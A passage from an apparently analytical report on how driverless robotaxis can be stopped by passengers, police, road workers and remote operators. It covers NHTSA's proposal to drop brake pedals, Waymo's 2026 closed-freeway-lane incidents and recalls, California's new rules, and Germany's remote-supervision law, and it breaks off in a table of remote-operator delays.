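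A car that waits for permission to restart resembles a factory emergency stop that latches, except that the car can be released remotely. The consortium left open whether passengers should be able to cancel an emergency stop. A quick cancellation would limit the harm of an accidental press. But it would also let an attacker undo a victim's request, and a car that slowed and then sped up again could confuse the driver behind. Waymo's option to cancel raises fewer problems because the passenger's request does not signal an emergency.

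The consortium's stop control also works through the ADS, which keeps monitoring the surroundings while it brakes. This suits emergencies such as a fire or a fight, when the ADS is still working, but not a failure of the ADS itself. "Always available" therefore means only that passengers can always reach the button, since the vehicle may not stop if the ADS has failed.

### Guarding the button

To discourage misuse, the consortium suggests warning labels, careful placement and a control that needs two motions, such as lifting a cover and then pressing. It defines misuse as using the system incorrectly because of a poor understanding of it, and abuse as deliberately defeating its safety measures. A passenger who presses the emergency button to get out at a shop may have misunderstood it, so a clear label might help, but it is less likely to stop someone who wants to disrupt traffic.

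A control that takes two motions does not follow ISO's single-action rule for emergency stops. It also gives passengers an extra step when they may be frightened, injured or unable to see. The consortium asks developers to consider passengers whose disabilities make the control hard to use, and a stiff cover or a button near the ceiling could be unusable for some of them.

In the earlier invented figures for an early ADS, the stop control prevented 400 units of harm and false stops caused 100. A cover that halves false stops prevents 50 units of that harm. But if the cover also delays people so that they catch only 35% of the failures instead of 40%, the control prevents 50 fewer units of harm, which cancels the gain.

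If the car pulls over safely and a false stop causes only 0.5 units of harm, the same cover prevents only 5 units of harm. Catching 39.5% of the failures instead of 40% would cancel that benefit. The button needs less protection when the car is better at choosing where to stop, so a heavy guard would be a poor choice for a control that only requests a pull-over.

The industry later relaxed its recommendation. In a best practice, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2020) recommends that every driverless vehicle in a managed fleet have a passenger-initiated emergency stop, an emergency call, or both, so a call button alone would be enough. The consortium also acknowledged that the industry had no consensus on how to balance passengers' control against the unexpected effects of using it in traffic. It gave public trust as a reason to offer passengers some control, but that reason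 does not require an immediate stop.

### The comparison with elevators

The consortium's executive director, Edward Straub, compared its approach to an elevator, where people understand that they do not control the car but can stop it or ask for help in an emergency. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) quotes him in its account of the best practice. The emergency features should be noticeably different from controls for ordinary interruptions, such as a change of route, just as an elevator's alarm button looks different from its floor buttons.

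The comparison with elevators works better for the call button than for the stop control. Many older elevators had a stop switch that any passenger could use. The North American elevator code, ASME A17.1, now requires the stop switch in a fully enclosed passenger car to be operated by a key or kept behind a locked cover. Passengers can still call for help, but they normally cannot stop the car themselves.

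One reason is that solid walls and doors protect passengers from most of the danger of the moving machinery. In an open car, a hand or piece of clothing could catch on the shaft wall, and an immediate stop could prevent an injury. In an enclosed car, a switch within everyone's reach still lets a prankster or an attacker hold the car between floors.

The elevator's history supports guarding a robotaxi's stop control and always providing a call button, but it does not show that a call button is enough. The code restricts who can stop an elevator, even though it runs on rails in its own shaft with no traffic behind it. A false stop in a traffic lane can do much more harm, which seems to be a reason not to put an emergency stop in a robotaxi. But the benefit of stopping is also greater in a robotaxi, because passengers in a stationary car can usually open the door and leave if the traffic around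 it lets them. Passengers in an elevator halted between floors are trapped, so stopping rarely helps them escape a fire or an attacker.

### The American proposal to remove the brake pedal

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the brake requirements for light vehicles in Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 135. The standard dates from 1995 and assumes that every vehicle has a driver. It therefore requires a foot pedal for the service brake, which slows and stops the vehicle in normal use, and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. In a notice on rules that hindered driverless vehicles, NHTSA (2019) used this requirement as its first example.

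On 26 June 2026 the agency proposed to apply the requirement only to vehicles with manual driving controls. Vehicles designed never to be driven by a human could leave out the pedal and the parking brake control. The main proposed differences below are based on two law firms' summaries, Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

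| Feature | Vehicle with manual controls | Vehicle without manual controls |
|---|---|---|
| Service brake | Foot pedal | On-board system |
| Parking brake | Hand or foot control | On-board system |
| Start of the measured stopping distance | Force on the pedal | Transmission of the electronic braking command |
| Brake warning light | Visible to the driver | Visible from every seat |
| Way for a passenger to request a stop | No requirement | Expected, but no requirement |

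The required stopping distances would not change. A vehicle travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 m with cold brakes, and within 89 m in at least one of two consecutive stops with hot brakes, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. These limits correspond to average decelerations of about 5.5 and 4.3 m/s².

NHTSA regards the two starting points for the measurement as equivalent. They largely are in a brake test, because both mark the moment when the brakes receive an instruction, but they differ for the person who wants to stop. A driver instructs the brakes directly by pressing the pedal, while a passenger who presses a button sends a request to the ADS, which may check the traffic and look for a place to stop before it sends a braking command.

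Suppose the ADS takes two seconds to send a braking command after a passenger presses the stop button at 100 km/h. The vehicle travels 56 m before the measurement begins and can then use the full 70 m, so it can stop 126 m after the button press and still pass the test. A vehicle whose ADS never responded to the button could also pass, because the test starts with a command that the ADS has already sent. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* similarly distinguishes the update, which ensures that vehicles can physically stop when commanded, from the separate requirements the agency is developing for how they perform in real driving.

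Braking tests are harder to define for a vehicle without a pedal. Test engineers now measure the force on the pedal. Without one, the braking command might be a target deceleration, a torque or an actuator position, and the industry has not agreed which of these is equivalent to a person pressing hard on the pedal. NHTSA would rely on the manufacturer's specification. The passenger's stop button would not necessarily trigger the hardest stop that the manufacturer specifies for the test.

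Brakes also grip less well as they get hot, and an electronic controller may compensate by increasing the pressure. Automotive Testing Technology International points out that the proposal does not settle whether testers should leave this compensation on. Leaving it on tests the vehicle as passengers would experience it but could hide how much the brakes themselves have weakened.

Sources disagree about what the requirement for on-board braking prohibits. Automotive Testing Technology International describes it as a ban on external command signals. The wording quoted in a comment from the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) is narrower and excludes a system in which the braking signal "can only be sent from outside the vehicle". Under that wording, a company could add a remote stop as long as the vehicle can also brake on its own.

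The parking brake would no longer have to work by friction, so it could be a mechanical lock in the drivetrain. It would still have to hold the vehicle on a 20% slope for five minutes by mechanical means alone. This requirement matches the 2019 consortium's advice on keeping a stopped vehicle still.

### An expectation without a requirement

NHTSA expects companies that remove the brake pedal to give passengers some way to direct the vehicle to stop. A passage quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* shows that the agency also expects the method to vary by manufacturer. In a footnote, however, the agency says it is "taking no position at this time" on how passengers should be able to do this or how the automated driving system should respond.

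A vehicle with no passenger stop control could therefore comply with the amended brake standard. If a company did fit one, it would not count as part of the service or parking brake, as AAMVA notes, so the standard would not govern how well it works. Passengers would be entitled to see a brake warning light from any seat, but not to have a stop button. NHTSA tentatively concluded that passengers need the warning so that they can decide whether and how to use the vehicle. That reasoning is easiest to apply before a trip, because once the vehicle is moving, a passenger can act on the warning only by requesting a stop.

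The agency intends to deal with passenger stops through its power over safety defects for now, and through performance standards for automated driving later. Its power over defects lets it investigate a badly designed control and oversee a recall, but usually only after the vehicle is on the road, and sometimes after someone has been hurt. Companies also have to guess whether the agency would consider something a defect, such as a button that takes 15 seconds to have any effect.

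On the day it proposed the change, NHTSA also withdrew its plan for AV STEP, a voluntary programme that would have required participating companies to report on their automated vehicles in return for possible exemptions. The agency expected few companies to join, according to Crowell & Moring. The reports might have shown how often passengers ask vehicles to stop, and why.

The brake rule was still a proposal when its comment period closed on 26 August 2026. NHTSA (2026) had extended the period by a month at a law firm's request. Until the agency issues a final rule, the existing requirement applies, and a manufacturer that wants to leave out the brake pedal needs an exemption.

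### Should the pedal stay?

NHTSA's main safety argument for removing the pedal is that passengers could misuse it, by accident or on purpose. A child might step on it, or a drunk passenger might stamp on it in fast traffic. Pressing the pedal could also override the ADS when there is good reason to keep moving. The pedal may also give passengers a false sense of control, since few would press it in time to avoid a sudden hazard.

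The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association welcomed the proposal as part of a federal framework for driverless vehicles, according to Truck News' *NHTSA proposes removing brake pedal from automated vehicles*. The proposal would give manufacturers a clear way to certify a cabin without driving controls. In its statement, the association supports the policy in general but does not say what passengers should have instead of a pedal.

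AAMVA, which represents the officials who run vehicle registration and enforce vehicle safety in the United States and Canada, asked NHTSA to keep manual brakes for emergencies involving passengers or first responders. It also asked the agency to settle how on-board braking and passenger stop controls will work together before removing the pedal. It expects that a lack of common rules would create ambiguity and inconsistency that put the public at risk.

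AAMVA's argument is weaker for the pedal than for common rules. Waymo doesn't allow riders to use the pedals in its cars, so keeping the pedals would not by itself give riders a permitted way to stop. A pedal also serves only one seat and has no obvious place in a cabin with inward-facing seats. AAMVA's comment does not address NHTSA's concern about misuse. First responders who have to move or secure a disabled vehicle may need manual controls for reasons that do not apply to passengers.

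The objection about inconsistency is stronger. The 1995 standard required a foot pedal, so anyone who had learned to drive one car also knew how to stop another. If each company designs its own control, a passenger may find a button on the ceiling in one robotaxi, a menu on a screen in the next and only a phone app in a third. The same symbol could mean "stop now" in one and "find somewhere to park" in another, and a passenger might not learn the difference until a fire, when it would be too late.

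NHTSA could standardise the passenger's control without keeping the pedal. It could require a button within reach of every seat, with a common symbol and immediate feedback, and set a maximum time before the vehicle starts to slow. A company could still choose its own sensors, brakes and method of finding a place to stop. This would address the objection about inconsistency. A guarded button that sends the ADS a stop request would also be harder to press by accident than a pedal on the floor, though someone could still press it as a prank.

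One reason to wait before writing a rule is that nobody has yet established which design works best. The 2019 consortium called for research into which deterrents are effective and practicable, and a rule written too early could require a cover that passengers cannot open when frightened. A useful study would test passengers without warning in a vehicle they had never ridden in, and measure how many found the control, how long they took and how many pressed the wrong one. It would need to include older and disabled passengers, because average results from young, healthy volunteers could fail to show that some people cannot open the cover.

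The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, a federation of American transport unions, wants NHTSA to withdraw the proposal. Its *NHTSA FMVSS 135 TTD Comments* (2026) argues that the agency should set minimum standards and tests for automated vehicles before they operate on public roads, rather than adapt old standards to suit them. Its evidence is mainly about vehicles that drove into emergency scenes and construction zones. Those incidents show that an ADS can drive where it should not, which supports testing its driving, but they do not show that a passenger with a pedal would have prevented them.

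Even if the proposal is withdrawn, NHTSA can still allow vehicles without driving controls on the road by exempting them from its standards. According to Funk and O'Neil, the consumer group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety complained that Zoox had not supported its promises with data. Such exemptions may become unnecessary once NHTSA finishes updating its standards. The agency would then lose a chance to examine a company's passenger controls before the fleet grows, unless its future standards for automated driving require such controls.

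## Stops ordered by police, firefighters and road workers

Police officers, firefighters and road workers usually have to stop a driverless car from outside, with no button to press. They raise a hand, set out cones or flares, sound a siren or park a patrol car across the road. The automated driving system (ADS) must detect the signal and recognize it as an order. These stops rely on the ADS even more than stops requested with a passenger's pull-over button, which sends the ADS a clear message.

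### From a raised hand to the brakes

An order given in the road has to pass through five steps:

1. **Detection.** The sensors pick up the person, the cones or the flashing lights.
2. **Authority.** The ADS classifies the person as someone entitled to direct traffic, not a pedestrian waving to a friend.
3. **Meaning.** It works out whether the order is to stop, slow down, follow or take another route.
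4. **Priority.** It puts the order above a green light, the planned route and its other driving goals.
5. **Holding.** It keeps the car still until the person releases it.

If each step works 99% of the time, independently of the others, about one order in 20 fails. Reducing that to one in 1,000 would require each step to fail no more than about once in 5,000 attempts.

The second step has no perfect solution. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what should happen if the person directing traffic is not a police officer and waves the car through a red light. The answer depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that ignoring a genuine order to stop does 100 units of harm, while stopping needlessly does 5. If P is the chance that the order is genuine, the car should stop when:

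100 × P > 5 × (1 − P)

An ADS should stop whenever P, the probability that the signal is genuine, is above about 5%. For a signal to drive through a red light, suppose that obeying a genuine signal avoids 1 unit of harm from delay and obeying a false one does 100 units of harm. The ADS should then go only if P is above about 99%. It can reasonably stop for anyone who might be an officer, but it needs much better evidence before it moves on a stranger's signal. On a fast road, however, a needless stop might do 50 units of harm, which raises the threshold for stopping to about 33%.

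An autonomous vehicle that stops for an officer may not stay stopped. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car and the junction appeared clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. The crash led to one of two recalls that Waymo filed in November.

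A factory emergency stop latches, meaning it stays in force until someone resets it, but the officer's order did not. An ADS could treat the last order as binding until the officer releases the car or has clearly left. But officers do not always wave on the last car before they leave, so the ADS would also need a time limit, after which it contacts remote staff for advice.

School buses signal the end of a stop more clearly, but Waymo's cars had trouble with that signal too. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that some cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on before it had turned off its red lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo updated its software, but The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the update had worked, because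 most of the violations it knew of happened after the update.

### Blocking the road, calling the company, immobilising the car

A patrol car parked across a lane can stop a driverless car that does not recognise the police, because the ADS only has to avoid hitting a large object, which is simpler than interpreting a gesture. However, an ADS that detects the patrol car but not the order to stay behind it may try to drive around it, as drivers often do with other obstacles.

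When police stop traffic on a wide road, they usually leave a gap that a vehicle could drive through. Hogan has seen a single officer control six lanes of traffic. Six American freeway lanes are about 22 m wide, and a patrol car turned sideways blocks about 5 m. The remaining 17 m is closed only if other drivers obey the officer.

Responders can also call the company, whose staff may be able to stop the car remotely. If the company takes 30 seconds to answer, a car travelling at 105 km/h will have gone another 875 m, and the officer still has to explain which car to stop and why. A call is more useful when the car is stationary or slowly circling a block.

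Companies write guides for responders that deal mostly with a car that has already stopped. Their details vary with the vehicle, but the steps are broadly these:

1. Call the company's emergency line, or speak to its staff through the car, and identify the vehicle.
2. Ask the staff to confirm that the car will not move off.
3. Secure the car by putting it in park, setting the parking brake or wedging the wheels.
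4. Open the doors to reach the passengers and, if there is a fire or a need to cut into the car, disconnect the battery.

The first two steps need a working phone or radio link and someone to answer. The third can work even if the ADS has failed, but only on a car that responders can safely reach.

| Method | What has to work | Use on a moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Hand signals, cones, flares or sirens | All five steps in the ADS | Yes |
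| Patrol car across the road | Collision avoidance, with no gap left open | Yes |
| Call to the company | Phone, staff, radio link and usually the ADS | Yes, after a delay |
| Parking brake, wheel wedges or disconnection | Physical access to the car | No |

The hardest case is a moving car whose ADS has missed an order to stop. Elliot Slade, a passenger, described such a ride on US 101 near San Francisco in May 2026 in The Western Journal's *Thousands of Self-Driving Cars Recalled After Vehicles Drove Through Construction Zones* (2026). He said his Waymo drove through cones into a construction zone and sped up, and a highway patrol officer chased it shouting "Stop Waymo". CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the car eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. Police could use tyre spikes, as they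 sometimes do against a fleeing driver, but that would endanger passengers who have no control over the car.

### Closed lanes in the spring of 2026

Road workers use cones and closure signs to order drivers to keep out of a lane, and the people working there rely on drivers to comply. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, and its cars were soon entering closed lanes.

Waymo listed the early cases in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

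Waymo gave two causes. The ADS sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and at other times it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better cameras might help with the first problem but not the second, because an ADS can detect every cone and still drive between them to avoid another hazard.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. Because it owns all of them, the recall consisted of a formal notice and a software update, which it began installing on 16 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made the car slow down when it might be in one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in those zones. Waymo added better information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. The company began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

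Slowing down when in doubt is a sensible part of this remedy. Under the assumptions used earlier, a car reacting by itself needs about 80 m to stop from 105 km/h and 20 m from 50 km/h. The lower speed also gives the ADS more time to interpret what is ahead. Stopping inside the zone could be worse, because the car might block construction vehicles or stand where live traffic merges.

### The November incidents and the freeway restriction

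The problem returned on 5 November 2026, when three Waymos drove into a construction zone, according to a spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The zone was an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes the entries as three separate occasions, but the spokesman counted them as one incident.

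The next day, California Highway Patrol officers were conducting a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind. This opens a gap in which crews can clear debris or reach an accident. A Waymo tried to pass the patrol cars and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

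Auto.cz's *Autonomní taxíky Waymo nesmí na kalifornské dálnice. Stahují se ze všech*, a Czech report based on American coverage, says that the car treated the police as an obstacle. That fits what the car did, but confirming it would require the car's own data. The police stopped the car by closing the gap, and said they had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

Also on 6 November, Waymo updated its software to make its cars less likely to encounter closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones, according to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The filing reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, for a total of 11 by 9 November.

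On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any California freeway. The restriction applies to both its deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). On 17 November the agency called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones with workers and equipment present. It said the latest incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action for the May incidents, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports.

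Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving. It suspended commercial freeway rides everywhere it offered them, but continued its service on city streets and its freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel.

On 19 November Waymo filed its two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Each appears to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had finished the update for hand signals on 6 November. At the end of the month it was still working on a fix for closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. The DMV will consider lifting the restriction once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

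### How Waymo's safety record bears on the case

Waymo claims that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. According to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars.

The closed-lane incidents were also rare compared with the size of the service. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, or about 2.9 million over the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, so the 11 incidents in that time amount to about one for every 260,000 trips. But most trips never pass a closed freeway lane, so a fairer rate would divide the 11 failures by the number of times a car met such a closure, which could be far smaller than the number of trips.

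Crash figures are also a poor measure of whether cars obey orders. A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone isn't counted, even if workers had to jump out of the way. Hogan suspects that the car on Interstate 280 would probably not have caused much harm, because Waymos are good at avoiding collisions. That may be right for an open road, but in a construction zone a person can step out from behind a truck well within the 80 m a fast car needs to stop.

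The strongest argument for the restriction is that the failures continued after repeated repairs. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April and again in May, and changed its software in June and again on 6 November, but its cars still entered coned-off lanes on 9 November. The DMV had reason to ask for proof that the next repair works before letting the cars return.

### California's rules of April 2026

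The DMV had new rules to draw on. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced their adoption on 28 April, with some provisions taking effect at once and others in stages. Several of them concern people who need to stop or move a driverless car:

- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, over a two-way link. They must also give responders access to a manual override and update their plans for dealing with responders every year.
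- Local emergency officials may declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must stay out of. The company has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its cars to leave.
- Police may issue a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" to the company when one of its cars commits a moving violation.
- The DMV may limit a company's fleet size, locations or speed, or the weather in which its cars operate, when public safety requires it.

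The 30-second limit applies to answering the call, not to stopping the car. The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, and a car may need longer to leave, especially if fire engines have blocked the street. A car that keeps driving at 50 km/h covers 1.7 km in two minutes, so officials need to send the message before the cars get close.

An order to clear a zone can conflict with an order to stop. A firefighter may raise a hand to keep a car from driving over a hose just as the company operating it tells it to leave. The ADS should follow the hand signal over the company's instruction, because the firefighter can see the hose and the company probably cannot.

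A violation notice gives the company a reason to fix the fault and leaves a record for the DMV, but it comes too late to stop the car. The DMV can act more immediately by imposing targeted restrictions. These let it take cars off one kind of road without closing the whole service, as the freeway restriction did in November. When the rules came out, Waymo said it was reviewing them and appreciated having been able to contribute, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026).

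The rules also require companies to report hard braking and cases where a vehicle becomes immobilised. These reports could help show how often stops go wrong, which is hard to learn from news stories.

### Texas and the federal letter

Texas tightened its robotaxi rules in June 2026 after robotaxis had blocked first responders. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) lists licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets as the main changes. A response plan can tell a fire crew whom to call and how to secure the car, but crews still have to learn a different plan for each company. Licensing matters because the state can make a company's licence depend on how its fleet behaves.

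In July, NHTSA wrote to companies across the industry about cars driving through emergency scenes, ignoring flares and traffic cones, and obstructing ambulances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*. The agency urged the companies to find solutions and planned meetings to make sure they did, but the letter did not give firefighters a way to stop a car. California acted on the same weakness four months later.

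### One way to immobilise any driverless car

Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of Chandler, a Phoenix suburb that Waymo serves, wants every company to use one standard approach. He told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that firefighters on a four-minute response will not look up which company and platform they are dealing with. He said they need to know at once how to immobilise the car, open its doors and reach its remote staff.

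Emergency crews need to keep a driverless car stopped more often than major fires or crashes would suggest. Austin recorded 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there. Only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital, but dispatchers treat the passenger as a possible heart attack if remote staff cannot tell whether the person is breathing. On each call, a paramedic may have to lean into a car with no driver and needs to be sure it will not move.

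A standard control on the outside of the car would have to meet several demands:

- A firefighter wearing gloves can find and use it within seconds, in smoke or darkness, on any make of car.
- It cuts drive power and applies the parking brake without relying on the ADS or the phone network.
- It leaves the doors usable and the hazard lights on.
- It latches, so that neither the ADS nor remote staff can move the car while someone is working on it.
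- A light or marker outside shows that the car is secure.
- A second action releases the wheels so that responders can push or tow the car.

The last demand matters because a locked car can be in the way. After the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, people had to move more than 60 Waymos, some of which were blocking emergency responders.

Pranksters could misuse the control, since anyone on the pavement could reach it. The designer could limit the harm by making the control work only when the car is stationary or moving at walking pace. A prank might then strand a car at a traffic light but could not halt one in fast traffic. Requiring a key shared by fire crews would deter more pranksters, but it would also prevent a bystander from stopping a car that is dragging someone. Neither version would stop a car speeding past a police block.

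A common system has precedents. In its desert races, DARPA supplied the same radio stop for all the teams' different vehicles. For ordinary cars, ISO 17840 sets a common layout and symbols for the sheets that tell rescuers how to immobilise a model and where to disconnect its power. But it standardises only the instructions, so a crew still has to identify the car and find the right sheet, which is what Dwiggins objects to.

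Some differences between companies come from their vehicles. A converted Jaguar has a steering wheel, pedals and a way to select park, while a Zoox has no manual driving controls, so the same instructions cannot work for both. Their batteries and disconnection points are also in different places. Companies may also prefer to route every stop through their own staff, who can check who is asking and what is happening around the car. An outside switch would bypass that check, and fitting one to thousands of existing cars would cost money.

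The mechanisms differ for these reasons, but carmakers could still give firefighters one standard handle or switch, connected to whatever brake and power system each vehicle has. They have little reason to agree on one voluntarily, because fire departments deal with most of the confusion. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, makes a similar point about robotaxi emergencies in general, saying that a company loses much of its incentive to act when someone else takes on the responsibility. A common control is therefore more likely to come from a regulator, which could require it as a condition of a permit.

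## Remote stops by operators, and forged or hostile stops

When nobody in or near a driverless vehicle can stop it, only a remote operator, who may work in another country, might still be able to. Remote operators may be able to advise the automated driving system (ADS), order one vehicle to stop, or halt a whole fleet. These three powers have different radio link requirements and could do different amounts of damage if misused.

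### Advice, single stops and fleet-wide halts

An operator giving advice needs a detailed picture of the scene, usually live video, and sends back a suggestion such as a path around a parked truck. The exchange can take several seconds because the ADS stays in control of the vehicle. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that remote specialists at Aurora, a driverless truck company, can only offer information or advice when a truck requests it. The truck follows a suggestion only if it can do so safely. If nobody answers, it makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

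An order to stop one vehicle is a much shorter message, but it has to reach the right vehicle quickly and come from someone entitled to send it. The operator also needs confirmation that the vehicle has received it. If the ADS can reject the order as it can reject a suggestion, the operator is still only giving advice. Interiano describes no way for a specialist to stop a truck that has not requested help. Staff at the robotaxi company Motional have slightly more power. They may direct a vehicle to stop in limited circumstances, such as at an emergency scene, though the ADS still carries out the manoeuvre.

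An operator cannot stop a vehicle remotely if the link between them is lost. The vehicle can either stop automatically when it loses the link, as with the heartbeat signals described earlier, or keep driving with no remote stop available.

In a fleet-wide halt, a company sends the same order to thousands of vehicles. It might need to do this after a faulty software update or a security breach, or when a regulator restricts its service, as California did with Waymo's freeway driving. The company can order cars to brake at once, pull over, finish their trips and take no more passengers, or stay off one kind of road.

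Some cars will always be out of reach when the company sends the order to stop. If 1% of a fleet of 3,000 has no signal, 30 cars keep driving. The company can stop these cars too by making their permission to drive expire. Each car receives permission for, say, the next ten minutes, and pulls over if it cannot renew it. But if the server that renews the permissions fails, every car in the fleet stops within ten minutes, and the result could resemble the Wuhan outage. A longer permission gives staff more time to repair the server, but it also lets unreachable cars drive for longer.

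### Germany's duty to allow a stop at any time

Germany requires level 4 vehicles to have a remote stop. Sections 1d to 1l of its road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909, last amended May 2026), allow these vehicles to drive without a driver in approved areas under "technical supervision". The act defines this as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it.

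Section 1e(2), number 8, requires that the technical supervision or the vehicle's occupants be able to deactivate the vehicle's equipment at any time ("jederzeit durch die Technische Aufsicht oder durch Fahrzeuginsassen deaktiviert zu werden"). The vehicle must then put itself into a minimal risk condition, which section 1d describes as a standstill in the safest possible place, with the hazard lights on and due regard for the traffic.

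German law therefore gives passengers a power that the American brake proposal only expects companies to provide. But "deactivate" is misleading, because the German stop is closer to a pull-over request than to a cut in power. It has the same weakness as other stops that depend on the ADS, unless the manufacturer has added a separate controller such as Ackermann's Safe Halt.

If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the law says the vehicle must not carry it out and must go into a minimal risk condition instead. The law has no such exception when the supervisor orders a deactivation.

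Number 10 of the same list also covers the loss of the link. The radio connection must be stable enough and protected against interference. If it breaks, or if someone gains access without permission, the vehicle must go into a minimal risk condition by itself. An empty car that loses its signal in a tunnel therefore must not simply continue its trip, although the safest place to stop might be beyond the tunnel. The section does not specify how long a gap must last to count as a break.

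The law ensures that the supervisor can stop the vehicle at any time, but section 1f requires them to do so only when the vehicle signals that it is necessary. They must then deactivate the driving function without delay. In a silent failure, the vehicle sends no such signal, and the supervisor may not be watching, because section 1e requires the vehicle to manage without permanent monitoring. The law therefore does not ensure that the supervisor will know when to stop the vehicle.

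Germany requires records that could show how well remote stops work. Under section 1g, the vehicle's keeper must store the commands sent to it from outside, the delay on the link and the times when someone deactivated the driving function. The federal vehicle authority can demand this data when it needs it to monitor safety. With enough of these records, researchers could replace some of this report's invented figures with measured ones.

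### Supervised machines away from public roads

The European Union is introducing a similar arrangement for autonomous mobile machinery, such as robots that work in fields, through its Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). The regulation excludes motor vehicles and tractors that have their own approval rules, so it will not apply to robotaxis.

According to CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary from the European farm machinery industry, an autonomous machine must send its supervisor information and alerts. The supervisor can stop the machine, restart it in autonomous mode or bring it to a safe position. The machine must also travel safely within a defined working area.

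A remote stop is easier to design for a field robot than for a car on the road. A farmer can keep other vehicles out of a field, so a stopped robot is much less likely to be hit than a car stopped in a traffic lane. But a supervisor who relies on alerts is as likely as the German supervisor to miss a failure that triggers no alert.

The Machinery Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027, despite two amendments. The first, from 2024, concerns goods that the EU needs in a crisis. The second is the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also postponed parts of the AI Act. The Northern Irish Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) explains how the Omnibus affects machinery. The European Commission must add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation, with effect from 2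 August 2028.

Those requirements include human oversight, so the AI Act's duty to provide a stop button should apply to some machines. The British government expects it to affect only a small number at first, because few current machines use AI for safety in a way that meets the high-risk threshold.

### Who is on duty, and how far away

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote staff. Waymo answered in the most detail. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) compares this with a fleet of some 3,000 robotaxis, or about 43 cars per agent. The real load is lighter because some cars are charging or parked.

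About half of Waymo's agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. Only American staff handle collisions and deal with the police. Tesla told Markey that all its operators work in Austin, Texas, and Palo Alto, California. It did not say how many it has, so outsiders can't work out how many cars each operator covers.

The table below combines information from the companies' letters with the delays listed in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The delays are for one-way messages and don't include the time a person needs to think.

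| Company | Delay | What the vehicle does without the link |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Median of 150 ms to US centres and 250 ms abroad | Drives on to a suitable place and pulls over |
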